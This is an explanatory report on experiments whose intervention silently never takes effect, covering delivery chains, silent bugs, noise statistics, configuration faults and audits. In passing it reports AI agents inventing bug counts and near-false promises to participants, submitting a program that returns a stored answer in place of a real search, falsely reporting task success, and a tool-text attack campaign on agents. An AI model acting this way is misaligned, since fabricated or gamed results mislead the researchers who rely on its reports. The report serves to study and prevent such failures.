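# Experiments in which the tested intervention never takes effect

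## What it means for an intervention not to take effect

An experiment compares results with and without a change, so the comparison is useful only if the change took effect. In machine learning, where most of an experiment is a computer program, the change can fail to take effect while the program still runs to the end, saves its files and prints plausible scores. Readers see almost the same score for both conditions and conclude that the idea does not work, although nobody has tried it. Human researchers make this mistake too, but it is harder to catch when an AI system writes the code, runs it and writes up the result, because fewer people look at the steps in between.

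A simple case comes from AI Village, a project that gives several AI models a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them a goal. In 2025 one of the goals was to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The models (GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They recruited 39 participants in 30 hours of work over two weeks. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that the survey the participants filled in did not contain the experimental condition.

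Claude Opus 4.1 originally wanted 90 conditions and 126 participants, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up rooms and time slots for in-person sessions. The organisers stepped in because the agents were about to promise people money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they could not provide. The agents then cut the design down and lost the intervention in the process. Grok 4 was assigned to plan the stimuli but got nothing done. Opus 4.1 took over, built the survey and, by Tekofsky's account, left the condition out; the agents had merged a recruitment form with the experiment itself. Three agents piloted the form, but it still went out unchanged. Tekofsky points out that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes. A survey is short enough for anyone to read through and see what is missing, which is rarely true of the code for a machine-learning experiment.

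### Terms

The intervention is the change whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, such as a new training method, an extra instruction, or an edit to a model's internal activity. An arm is one of the conditions being compared. There is usually a treated arm, which is meant to get the intervention, and a baseline arm, which is meant to match it in everything else. A null result is a finding of no detectable difference between arms, whatever the reason.

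An intervention is delivered when it reaches the computation that produces the measured outcome. If it never does, the arm labeled "treated" is a no-op condition, named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing, because the intervention has not changed the computation behind the arm's score. The AI Village study had no treated arm at all, because its survey included no condition.

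Partial delivery means the intervention reaches only some of the examples, tokens, layers or runs meant to receive it. This is harder to recognise than complete failure because the arms still differ. Suppose an instruction raises accuracy by ten points when prompts include it, but a bug drops it from four in five prompts. The treated arm then gains only two points, which makes a strong method look weak.

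A research agent is an AI system that writes experiment code, runs it and reports the results with little human help. It is typically a language model with access to a code editor and a command line. It often produces a finished write-up, but the code does not always match the method the write-up describes.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer first brings information from earlier token positions into each position, then processes each position separately. It adds its output to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer and *f*(*x*) is what the layer computes, the stream leaves as *x* + *f*(*x*). After the last layer, the model computes its prediction of the next token from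 the stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also add a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *a*, to it. This is the usual way to steer a model towards some behaviour. If *a* is zero, the model is unchanged.

Researchers generally make such an edit with a hook, a function they attach to part of the network. The hook runs whenever that part runs, and it can read or change the part's output. Hooks are popular because they don't require changes to the model's own code. For the same reason, the model can run without them, so a missing hook causes no error.

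Fine-tuning changes the model more permanently, by training it further on new examples so that its weights (the numbers it learned in its original training) shift. To save memory, researchers often freeze the weights and instead train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices. The adapter is usually saved in a separate file, and a script that loads the model without that file will measure the original model.

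### The delivery chain

An intervention has to get through six steps between the idea and the number in the table. For example, a research agent might have to test whether adding a certain vector to the residual stream at layer 12 makes a chatbot flatter its users less.

1. The plan specifies the intervention. Here the chain breaks if the agent's plan names a "steered" arm and explains at length how to score flattery, but never fixes the vector or its strength.
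2. The configuration sets it. The agent copies the baseline's settings file for the treated arm, renames it, and leaves the strength at zero.
3. The code reads the setting. The file has a value for "steering_strength", the program looks for "steer_strength", finds nothing and falls back on its default, which is zero.
4. The code that applies the intervention runs. The agent attaches its hook to one copy of the model and generates the answers with another.
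5. Running it changes the computation. The hook runs and adds the vector, but the function does not return the sum, so the model continues with the old stream.
6. The change reaches the measured outcome. The steered model writes its answers to a new file, and the scoring script opens last week's.

None of these breaks stops the program. The AI Village survey failed at one of the first two links, between the reduced plan and the form.

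Evidence that one link worked is only weak evidence that later links did. A log that records a steering strength of 8 shows that somebody set the value and perhaps that the code read it. Evidence about a later link is more useful because it also covers the links before it. If the stream after layer 12 differs between the two arms by the intended vector, then the setting, the reading and the execution must all have worked, at least on the inspected examples, although the scoring script may still open the wrong file.

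When the intervention is an instruction, a document or a tool for an agent, the agent also has to use it, which is called uptake. A document can be in the right folder, under the right name, in every run of the treated arm without the agent ever opening it.

Many interventions fail to take effect because of what software engineers call silent bugs. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam et al., 2021) uses the term for faults that make a program compute or behave wrongly without a crash, a hang or an error message. The study found 77 silent bugs that developers had reproduced and fixed among 1,168 closed bug reports on Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks. According to the paper, programmers who run into a silent bug will often suspect their own code first.

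Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* why such faults are hard to test for. A crash is recognisable in any program, but to recognise a wrong output, a tester has to know the right one, which depends on the function, its inputs and the calls around it. Zhang and colleagues sort silent bugs into nine types and find that eight have no general test or only a partial one. Their tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, the library behind much of current AI research, and 74% of these had been there for more than three years.

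Both studies deal with faults in libraries that have a great many users. A script that an agent has just written has one user, and the experiment was supposed to find out what the right output is, so there is little to show that an output is wrong. An intervention can also fail to take effect without a bug in the ordinary sense, because code can match, line by line, a plan that leaves the intervention out.

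### What a no-op condition is not

An intervention that takes effect but doesn't help can produce the same table as one that never takes effect. If the agent adds the vector, confirms that the residual stream has changed, and finds the chatbot as flattering as before, it has learned something about that vector. But if the vector was never actually added, the experiment didn't test it, and its cell in the table should be empty rather than zero.

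In other cases the intervention takes effect but the score is wrong. This is a measurement error, as when a script opens the right file but marks good answers as bad. Scoring, the last step, can also produce a no-op condition if the script scores the wrong file, because those answers were produced without the intervention.

Telling the two apart can take some care, as a bug report in Tambon and colleagues illustrates. A user trained a toy model on four data points, saved it and reloaded it. Accuracy was 50% before training, 100% after it, and 50% again after the reload. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the weights, but the loss in the user's printout fits better with an intact trained model and a faulty accuracy calculation. The loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, was 0.90 before training, fell to zero, and was still zero after the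 reload. If the model had returned to its untrained state, the loss should have been somewhere near 0.90 again.

An invented result is a different kind of failure, which also occurred in AI Village. The model o3 spent most of its time logging 26 software bugs that Tekofsky considers fictional. It also drew a graph to show that Google Drive links stop working after the sixth use. Tekofsky suspects that o3 made up the counts and that the agents were garbling the links whenever they condensed their own memory. Unlike an invented number, which has no computation behind it to inspect, a no-op condition leaves a full trail of logs and model outputs. The averages in the table follow correctly from that trail, so a reviewer who looks only for fabrication will pass the result.

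### Non-events, type III errors and manipulation checks

People who evaluate schools and social programmes encountered this problem half a century ago. In 1973 Charters and Jones warned evaluators in education about the risk of appraising "non-events", programmes that were proposed but never carried out in the classroom. Later that decade, according to Rhoads, Montrosse-Moorhead and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation Fidelity*, Sechrest and Redner advised evaluators to report a treatment's strength and integrity. Strength meant how strong the treatment would have to be, compared with usual practice, to produce the desired effect. Integrity meant how closely the treatment was carried out as planned. Evaluators were slow to follow this advice. When Lipsey and colleagues reviewed evaluations in 1985, more than 70% gave no information on either, or only a general remark without data.

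Dobson and Cook called this mistake a type III error in 1980. In statistics, a type I error is finding an effect that does not exist, and a type II error is missing one that does. A type III error is drawing a conclusion about a programme that did not take place as planned, though the measurements themselves may be sound. Dobson and Cook had studied a programme for ex-offenders. Hasson (2010) reports in *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* that only one in twenty of the ex-offenders received the programme described in the methods section. Most of the outcome data for the treated group therefore came from people who had received something else or nothing.

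Mitroff and Bonoma use the term differently. Their "error of the third kind" is the probability of conducting the wrong experiment. The fault lies in the assumptions behind the study, so even delivering the intervention perfectly would not correct it.

Evaluators also began to measure separate aspects of delivery. Hasson, following earlier work, defines reach as the proportion of intended clients who took part, dose delivered as how much of the programme staff provided, and dose received as how far participants engaged with it. The close counterparts in a machine-learning experiment are the share of examples the intervention reached, how much of it reached them, and, for agents, how far they used it.

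Experimental psychologists routinely use a manipulation check to measure whether a treatment produced the intended state. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains why this matters most after a null result. In its example, participants listen to happy or sad film music and then recall equal numbers of happy and sad childhood events. Mood may have no effect on such memories, or the music may not have changed anyone's mood. Only a measurement of mood can distinguish between the two explanations.

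Checking that a manipulation worked is an old precaution, but many studies omit it. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, quote Leon Festinger's warning, in one of the first articles on laboratory experiments, that it is rarely safe to assume a manipulation will succeed. They counted 614 empirical articles published in five psychology journals between January 2015 and February 2016, and found that a third included a check. They also describe a study in which the experimenters hid an instruction in a long paragraph to see who was reading. The experimental treatment affected only the participants who found the instruction. More than 30% missed it, which in this report's terms is a failure of uptake.

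Hauser and colleagues nevertheless distrust most checks, because asking about a person's state can change it. In one experiment, sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but the effect vanished when the experimenters asked about their feelings first. Software mostly avoids this problem. A hook that only reads the residual stream doesn't change the model's answers, and an experimenter can confirm this by running the same input without the hook. Testing an agent is more like testing a person, because a question about whether it has read its instructions becomes part of its context and may prompt it to go back and read them.

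## What the numbers look like when both arms are the same

In a no-op condition, the experimenter in effect runs the baseline twice and labels one run "treated". If every step is deterministic, the two scores agree to the last digit. If something varies between runs, such as the random seed, the sampling of tokens or the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers, the scores differ a little, as they would between any two baseline runs. If the intervention is instead partly delivered, the effect is real but too small.

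### Identical scores

At temperature zero, a language model always chooses its most probable next token, so it should give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. If the treated arm's answers match the baseline's character for character on hundreds of prompts, the intervention probably never reached the model. The next section describes a security study in which this happened.

Matching scores are weaker evidence than matching answers that an intervention never took effect. A test of 200 right-or-wrong items has only 201 possible scores, and two arms with a true accuracy of 60% and unrelated errors will get the same score about 4% of the time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of a coding agent on a task where one had led by 0.300 in a single run. Over three repeats, both scored exactly 0.800 every time. Jarmak points out that a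 fixed test suite gives the same score to many different runs, so the agents may have behaved differently. An intervention can also take effect but leave every temperature-zero answer unchanged, if it shifts the model's probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

Two arms can also have the same result because neither ran. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), a paper on agents that falsely report success, describes a first benchmark run in which both baseline systems had a fabrication rate of 100%. The software that runs the agents had rejected a newly added command-line flag and quit within a second. The baseline scripts had suppressed the error, and the benchmark had recorded each task as done even though no model had run in any baseline cell. The paper concedes that if a subtler bug had produced a plausible rate of 30%, the result would have been published unchallenged.

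### Why identical arms rarely tie

Most language-model services do not reliably return the same text for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

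The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU's programs split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, so other users' requests change the last digits of the model's probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the swapped token. When the researchers substituted GPU programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Fixing the random seed would not have helped, because this variation need not come from a random-number generator, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

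Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the twelve combinations was 9 points on a set of 30 competition problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

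So a difference between the treated arm's answers and the baseline's does not show that the intervention is doing anything. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained model with itself on 200 mathematics problems. On the second pass, it failed nine problems it had solved on the first and solved six it had failed, which would look like a small loss of ability in a paper on training. To test the batching explanation directly, they ran two passes with 64 requests in progress at once, and 16 verdicts changed between them. With one request at a time, four changed.

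Results vary more between runs for agents than for models answering single questions, because one changed token can lead to a different command, file and plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

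In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Each run had a seed number, but they state that no code read it. The seed was therefore an intervention with 52 levels and no effect, yet a plot of score against seed would have shown plenty of variation. Scores varied more among the runs of a typical pairing than the average scores varied among the six pairings.

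A larger example is *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026), which tests a tool that inspects a web application when a coding agent's first attempt fails and gives the agent its findings for a second try. The developers disabled the tool for 20 projects of kinds they expected to benefit little. On those projects, the agent completed 34.5% of tasks in the baseline arm and 31.2% in the arm that nominally had the tool. The differences were much larger in smaller groups, with completion falling from 38% to 17% on five full-stack projects and rising from 45% to 60% on three miscellaneous ones. Each project is a chain of 20 tasks that ends when the agent fails one of them twice, so an early failure can leave nearly all of the project's tasks uncompleted.

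Yang and colleagues also treat every difference in first-attempt scores as noise, even on projects where the tool was active. This is less safe on those projects, because if the tool helps the agent complete a task on the second attempt, the agent can then make a first attempt at the next task.

### How large a gap to expect

Suppose two identical arms each have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on its own 200 independent items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for the noise.

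1. The standard error of one arm's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.
2. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.035² + 0.035²) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.
3. The average size of a normally distributed error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. The typical gap is therefore about 4 points.

One time in twenty, the gap will exceed 9.6 points in one direction or the other.

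Most experiments give both arms the same items, which reduces the noise because a hard item is hard for both. Only items whose verdicts differ between the arms affect the difference in accuracy. If the arms are identical, each of these items is equally likely to raise or lower the difference by 1/*n*, where *n* is the total number of items. The standard error of the difference is then √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of items whose verdicts differ. Two arms with unrelated errors at 60% accuracy disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of items, which again gives a standard error of 4.9 points.

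| Two identical arms, 200 items | Items with different verdicts | Standard error of the difference | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 48% | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the arms | 24% | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Temperature zero, first comparison by Xu and colleagues | 7.5% | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Temperature zero, one request at a time | 2% | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |
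| Fully deterministic | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The gap that Xu and colleagues saw, nine losses against six gains, was 1.5 points, right at the typical value.

These figures assume that items change verdict independently. WatchPoint's chained tasks break that assumption, which is why its gaps were so much wider. Experiments that train a model have another source of noise, because training runs with different seeds produce different models. A significance test on the models' answers may correctly detect that difference, and the experimenter may then wrongly attribute it to the method. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) compared an approach with itself on a task of finding names in text. In up to 26% of cases the difference was "significant" at a threshold that should allow 5%.

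### The best of several no-op variants

A research agent usually tries more than one variant. Suppose it tries five, none of which takes effect, and reports the best one's lead over a single baseline, with 200 independent items per arm as before. Each variant's score is 60% plus an error with a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of five independent normal errors is on average 1.16 standard errors above zero, or about 4 points. The baseline's error averages zero, so the best variant's expected lead is about 4 points.

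Because the six arms are the same, each is equally likely to come first, so at least one of the five variants beats the baseline five times in six. There is about a 9% chance that at least one variant beats the baseline by more than 9.6 points, enough to count as significant in a single comparison.

Giving all six arms the same items also helps here. If any two arms disagree on 7.5% of the items, the expected lead falls to about 1.6 points. Rerunning the winner on fresh items would remove the bias, since its luck would not carry over. However, a few reruns don't reliably identify the better of two close arms. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

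### Partial delivery and the dilution formula

Suppose an experiment has *N* cases and the intervention reaches a fraction *f* of them. The cases it reaches change by *t* on average, and the others don't change at all. The total change is *f* × *N* × *t*, and dividing by *N* gives the average:

observed effect = *f* × *t*

If the effect is the same across cases, *t* is also the effect full delivery would have had. Companies that test website changes use the same formula, because many users assigned to a new design never open the page it is on. *Zero to Hero* (2021) estimates the effect on the users who encountered the change, then multiplies it by their share of all assigned users. The result is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect over everyone assigned to the treatment.

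If an intervention would change accuracy by 10 points but the hook edits only the first prompt in each batch of eight, the observed effect is 10/8 = 1.25 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an effect one eighth as large needs 8² = 64 times the sample for the same chance of detection. With unpaired arms near 60% accuracy, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect takes about 380 items per arm, while a 1.25-point effect takes about 24,000. With 200 items per arm, a 1.25-point effect is a quarter of the standard error, and the table would look just like one from a no-op condition.

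The factor of 64 applies when the seven untouched prompts are as noisy as the edited one. An experimenter who knows which prompts the hook reached can analyse those alone, and then needs eight times as many items, about 3,000 per arm. The factor is also about eight if both arms use the same items and everything else is deterministic, because the difference between arms is then exactly zero for every untouched prompt. In that case the fault is easy to see in the individual answers, since only every eighth one can change.

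Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, tested whether a group of cooperating agents answers better when it can recall its reasoning on earlier questions. Recall was possible for only 24% of the questions, which diluted any effect on overall accuracy. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy across all questions reached up to 4.6 points. By the dilution formula, that is compatible with an effect of 19 points where recall was possible. They therefore looked separately at 138 questions where recall was possible and found a change of −1.2 points, with an interval from −7.3 to +4.6. This result is much more informative than the diluted figure, but still too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

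Dividing an observed effect by *f* gives a misleading estimate when delivery depends on the same things as the effect. If a length limit removes the instruction from long prompts, where it would have helped most, the division recovers the effect on short prompts but understates the effect it would have had on long ones.

The formula also fails when cases that the intervention missed change anyway. This normally happens within a single answer or run, since a vector added at one token influences every later token, and an agent that reads a hint at step 3 still has it at step 30. The fraction *f* should therefore count separate examples or runs. Reaching half the layers, or putting an instruction in only some of a model's training examples, may produce nearly all of the effect or none of it. The formula also doesn't hold for scores that aren't simple averages over independent cases, such as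 progress along WatchPoint's chains, where completing one extra task can make many more available.

### Reading a results table

A reader who knows the accuracies and the number of items can estimate the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared very many pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions once, the standard error of the difference is generally about equal to that of a single score. For 200 items and accuracies near 60%, that is 3.5 points. A gain of 3 points is then compatible with a small benefit, no benefit, a strong intervention that took effect in a quarter of the cases, or two runs of the baseline. A reader can't tell these apart from the table, and how likely the last one is depends on how often such faults occur, which a later section covers.

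Repeated ties are stronger evidence than a single tie that the two arms are the same. Two arms with unrelated errors tie on one 200-item test about 4% of the time, but on three such tests in a row only about 7 times in 100,000. Even if both arms are tested on the same items and their results differ on just 7.5% of them, the chance of three ties in a row is about one in a thousand. A treated row that matches the baseline row to the last digit on every benchmark is a reason to ask for the individual answers.

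A gap far beyond the noise rules out two identical computations, but it doesn't show that the intervention named in the table caused the gap. In one comparison by Son and colleagues, memory seemed to add 37 points, but they had repaired the step that extracts the answer letter in only one arm. With the same repair in both arms, the gap was 1 point. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports a different mistake, in an arm that was supposed to break the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it. The first version made a consistent one-to-one substitution, which changed the program but left every link intact. A full draft of the paper included a conclusion based on that version before a manipulation check exposed the error.

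Son and colleagues also discovered that neither arm had any memory in all their earlier memory tests, because the system stored its reasoning but never read it back. They corrected four measurement faults before they trusted the result, none of which was visible in the results table.

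## Settings and labels that never reach the code

A setting passes through several pieces of code before it affects anything. A parser reads it from the command line and puts it in a configuration object, a constructor copies it into the part of the program that needs it, and a branch acts on it. Each step can drop the setting without raising an error.

Suppose a research agent wants to know whether a model answers more accurately when eight worked examples precede each question. It runs the treated arm with the flag `--num-examples 8` and the baseline without it. This is the relevant part of the program:

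```python
parser.add_argument("--n-examples", type=int, default=0)
args, unknown = parser.parse_known_args()
config = vars(args)

def build_prompt(question, config):
    try:
        examples = load_examples(config.get("n_examples", 0))
    except Exception:
        examples = []      # carry on without examples
    return "\n".join(examples + [question])
```

Both arms send the question without examples because the program defines `--n-examples`, not `--num-examples`. Python's `parse_known_args` puts unrecognised flags in a separate list, which this program never reads. `parse_args` would have stopped with an error. Correcting the flag may not be enough, because the function that loads the examples catches every exception. If the examples file is missing, the function continues with an empty list, and the agent may still save the answers as `eight_examples.json`.

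### From the command line to the branch

Some settings are lost before the parser starts. A long command often spans several lines, with a backslash at the end of every line but the last. If one backslash is missing, the shell starts the program with only the flags up to that point. The shell prints an error about the next line only after the program finishes, which may be hours later.

If a programmer declares a yes-or-no flag with `type=bool`, Python's `argparse` converts any non-empty text to `True`, so `--use-memory False` turns memory on. A baseline arm run with that flag also gets the intervention, so the arms are the same.

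When a setting in a configuration object has no effect, the usual cause is a misspelt or misplaced key. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs and hundreds of automatic checks on its own state. In 67 of the checks, the code to run was stored under one field name, but the program read a different field. The program therefore ran an empty string, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu broke the system on purpose and saw that the checks still passed.

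Defaults can also overwrite a correct value. Many programs merge the user's settings with a list of defaults and, where both contain the same key, keep the value merged last. If a program merges the defaults last, it discards the user's value for any key that has a default.

A setting passed to a constructor can fail to take effect in two common ways. Many constructors accept any named argument and ignore the ones they don't use, so that old scripts keep working with new versions of a library. If the new version has renamed a setting, the old name has no effect. A constructor may also copy a value, so that later edits to the original don't change the copy. For example, a dropout layer, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, keeps the rate it was built with. If the agent edits the configuration afterwards, the saved settings file shows the new rate but training continues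 at the old one. A reviewer will probably look at that file first and may therefore miss the fault.

A setting may reach the right function and still not select the right branch. In another of Wu's incidents, a function looked for a registry file in three places and found it in none of them. The function fell back to a mode without filtering and stayed there for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry. The unit tests passed the whole time because the programmers had put the test files where the function expected them.

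*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate case from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research runs by AI agents. The agent had to search through many modifications of a quantum error-correcting code for the one with the lowest error rate. Its submitted program contained a real search, but ran it only if the environment variable `QEC_RUN_SEARCH` (a setting read from the system the program runs on) was "1". The default was "0", and nobody set the variable during scoring, so the program wrote out an answer that the agent had stored in the code.

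The agent disclosed this in a comment in the program, which explains both the stored answer and the variable. Fei and colleagues think an earlier session of the same search probably produced the answer, so it may well be a good one. They still classify the run as invalid because the scored program looked up its answer instead of searching for it. If an experimenter had used this program to compare two search methods, both arms would have returned the same stored answer.

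Fei and colleagues remark that the submission passes every check short of tracing which branch runs. A simple counter of the candidates examined would have been enough, since it would have read zero. Setting the variable might not have switched the search on, because the program checks for the text "1", and a user who set it to "true" would have got the stored answer again. Environment variables are also easy to lose. Many experiments run in containers, isolated environments that do not inherit these variables from the host machine unless somebody passes them on.

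A cache can also keep an intervention from taking effect. To save time and money, many programs store a model's answers and reuse them when the same question comes up. If the program looks up answers by model name and question alone, whichever arm runs second gets the first arm's answers and never calls the model. Hosted models rarely repeat a long text exactly, so identical long answers in both arms suggest a cache. Another sign is that the second arm finishes in seconds or costs nothing. Looking up answers by the full text of the request, including everything the intervention adds, prevents the problem.

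### How often AI-written code hides its errors

A few observational studies have looked at how AI-written code handles errors. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 code changes by AI assistants from 6,299 public projects and ran standard analysis tools on the code before and after each change. The tools found 484,366 new problems, of which 41,374 (8.5%) were overly broad exception handlers like the one in the example above. These handlers are therefore common in absolute terms, but the study had no human-written changes for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI assistants write them more often than people do.

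*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compares how often AI-written and human-written code hides its own failures. For example, a function that cannot save its data might log a warning but still return "ok". Parris wrote a scanner for such code and ran it on 955 files by AI agents and 955 by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI-written code and 0.242 in the human code. For Python, the main language of machine learning, the figures were 0.293 and 0.129.

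The largest gap was in exception handling, with 263 failures against 185. The counts were about equal, at 33 and 35, for explicit fallbacks, the category closest to an arm that quietly reverts to the baseline. An earlier pilot also found no real difference in Python, with 100 files per group. So there is moderate evidence that AI systems swallow errors more often than people do, but none that they write more fallbacks.

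Parris suspects that training is the cause, because human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong result. His data cannot test that explanation. They also come from one author using his own scanner, which flags patterns that a programmer may have chosen for good reason. Neither study looked specifically at experiment scripts, so neither measures how often a treated arm runs as the baseline without anyone noticing, which is the figure that would help most in judging a null result.

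Having another model review the code may not help much. Parris gave a language model three files and the scanner's checklist. The scanner had failed the files on 22 checks in total, and the model passed them on 17 of those. Parris counts the 17 as misses by the model, although some could be false alarms by the scanner.

### Labels with nothing behind them

A run can also have a label that was never connected to any setting. Software for large experiments usually works through a queue of runs, with columns for the task, the model and the experimental arm. If the code that builds the model's input never reads one of these columns, the column still appears in the results, and an analyst can sort the scores by it.

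In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found this problem in their own security campaign, which tested whether text supplied with an agent's tools can make the agent misuse them, and whether defences prevent this. Four small open-weight models used harmless local tools through an interface in the style of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of telling a model which tools it has. The campaign produced 10,200 rows of results, 2,550 for each model.

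Ahmed and Abbas audited these rows with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one, so a program can compare thousands of long inputs quickly. The audit went as follows:

1. They hashed the text of each task together with the actions it called for. The queue's 150 task identifiers came down to 15 distinct tasks.
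2. They checked the hashes of what the model had received, separately for the system prompt, the task, the list of tools, any retrieved documents and any defence text. The list of tools came in three versions, so there were 45 distinct combinations.
3. They combined the hash of each complete request with the exact model and version that received it. Across four models, this gave 180 distinct requests.
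4. Only then did they attach the campaign's own labels to the groups.

Reconstructing the design from the delivered text showed that the experiment carried out was much smaller than the one planned. Starting from the labels would have recovered the planned design, with rows in every cell.

The plan included several families of attack texts from existing benchmarks. The campaign's records contained 234 entries for these texts, but the hash field was empty in each, and the program had set the retrieved content to "none". The results included the names of the texts and their families, but not the texts themselves. The defence labels did not correspond to any actual defence either. Across 168 groups of duplicate runs, changing the defence label did not change the prompt, the complete request, the model's output or the actions that followed.

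The identical prompts alone would not have shown whether the defences took effect, because some defences act only after the model has answered, for instance by blocking a tool call. Ahmed and Abbas therefore propose a procedure that counts a defence as delivered if either the text in the model's input changes or the running program takes a different branch. The procedure also stops if a hash is missing, because a simple comparison would report a match between an empty planned hash and an empty delivered one.

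| What the campaign listed | What reached the models | What it can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts in several families | Nothing | Whether one family works better than another |
| Several defence conditions | The same requests under every label | Whether any defence works |
| Separate runs to measure usefulness | The same requests as in the unaltered arm | Whether security costs usefulness |
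| Two altered versions of the tool list | Distinct requests in all 60 matched sets | Nothing lost through non-delivery |

The audit also reduced the effective sample size from 10,200 rows to at most 180 distinct requests. The campaign had sent each request between 11 and 162 times, and because the models always chose their most probable next token, the output was the same every time. These repeats add no information about how models behave on other tasks. Counting all 10,200 rows as independent would have understated the standard error by a factor of about √(10,200/180), or 7.5, even if the 180 requests were independent. They probably are not, because they come from only 15 distinct tasks.

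The audit also found a fault in the scoring. The grading program could record a successful attack only when a run was labelled as having an altered tool list, so it could class the same behaviour as harmless in one arm and as an attack in another. Ahmed and Abbas graded the runs again without the label and found that 58 of the 70 requests originally marked as successful or attempted attacks were authorised work. This kind of measurement error means that a no-op condition need not produce a null result, because a scorer that uses the label can show an effect for a treatment that nobody delivered.

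Three verified leaks of protected data and one other unauthorised action remain under the new grading for the two treatments that did reach the models. All four involve the same model, and none occurred with the unaltered tool list. Ahmed and Abbas report them as individual cases and do not estimate an effect from them.

The campaign had looked careful by ordinary standards, with frozen code, negative controls and a full set of passing tests. It had also saved hashes for every attempt. These were evidence, available before the audit began, that the defence conditions were identical, but no test compared the hashes between conditions.

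### Ablations that change no code

Research agents often deliver an intervention by editing code instead of changing a setting, and the edit can fail silently. For example, a command that replaces one piece of text in a file with another can report success even if the original text isn't there and the file is unchanged. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) documents this in an attempt to repair scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, where the agent carried on as though it had changed the code.

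A setting that never reaches the code is a particular risk in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that performs ablations on programs for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. For each ablation, the agent copies the same starting version of the code, edits the copy, trains the model and measures the change in prediction error. It completed 92% of its ablation tasks on three such programs.

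About half of the failures occurred because the agent could not match a component's name in the paper to a place in the code. For instance, it tried to remove the "Decomposed latent space" from a program called BioLORD. The name refers to the separation of known from unknown influences on a cell, which the code implements in functions and fields with other names. After ten attempts, the log contained the message "No tracked files were modified", and the system recorded a failed ablation.

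If it had trained the untouched copy instead, the run would have finished normally and returned a valid score, which is all that "executability", one of the paper's quality measures, requires. The change in error would have been zero, apart from training noise. This false zero would not have stood out, because some of the real changes are that small. Removing BioLORD's classification module changed its error by 0.05%, and removing a component of another program changed that program's error by 0.30%.

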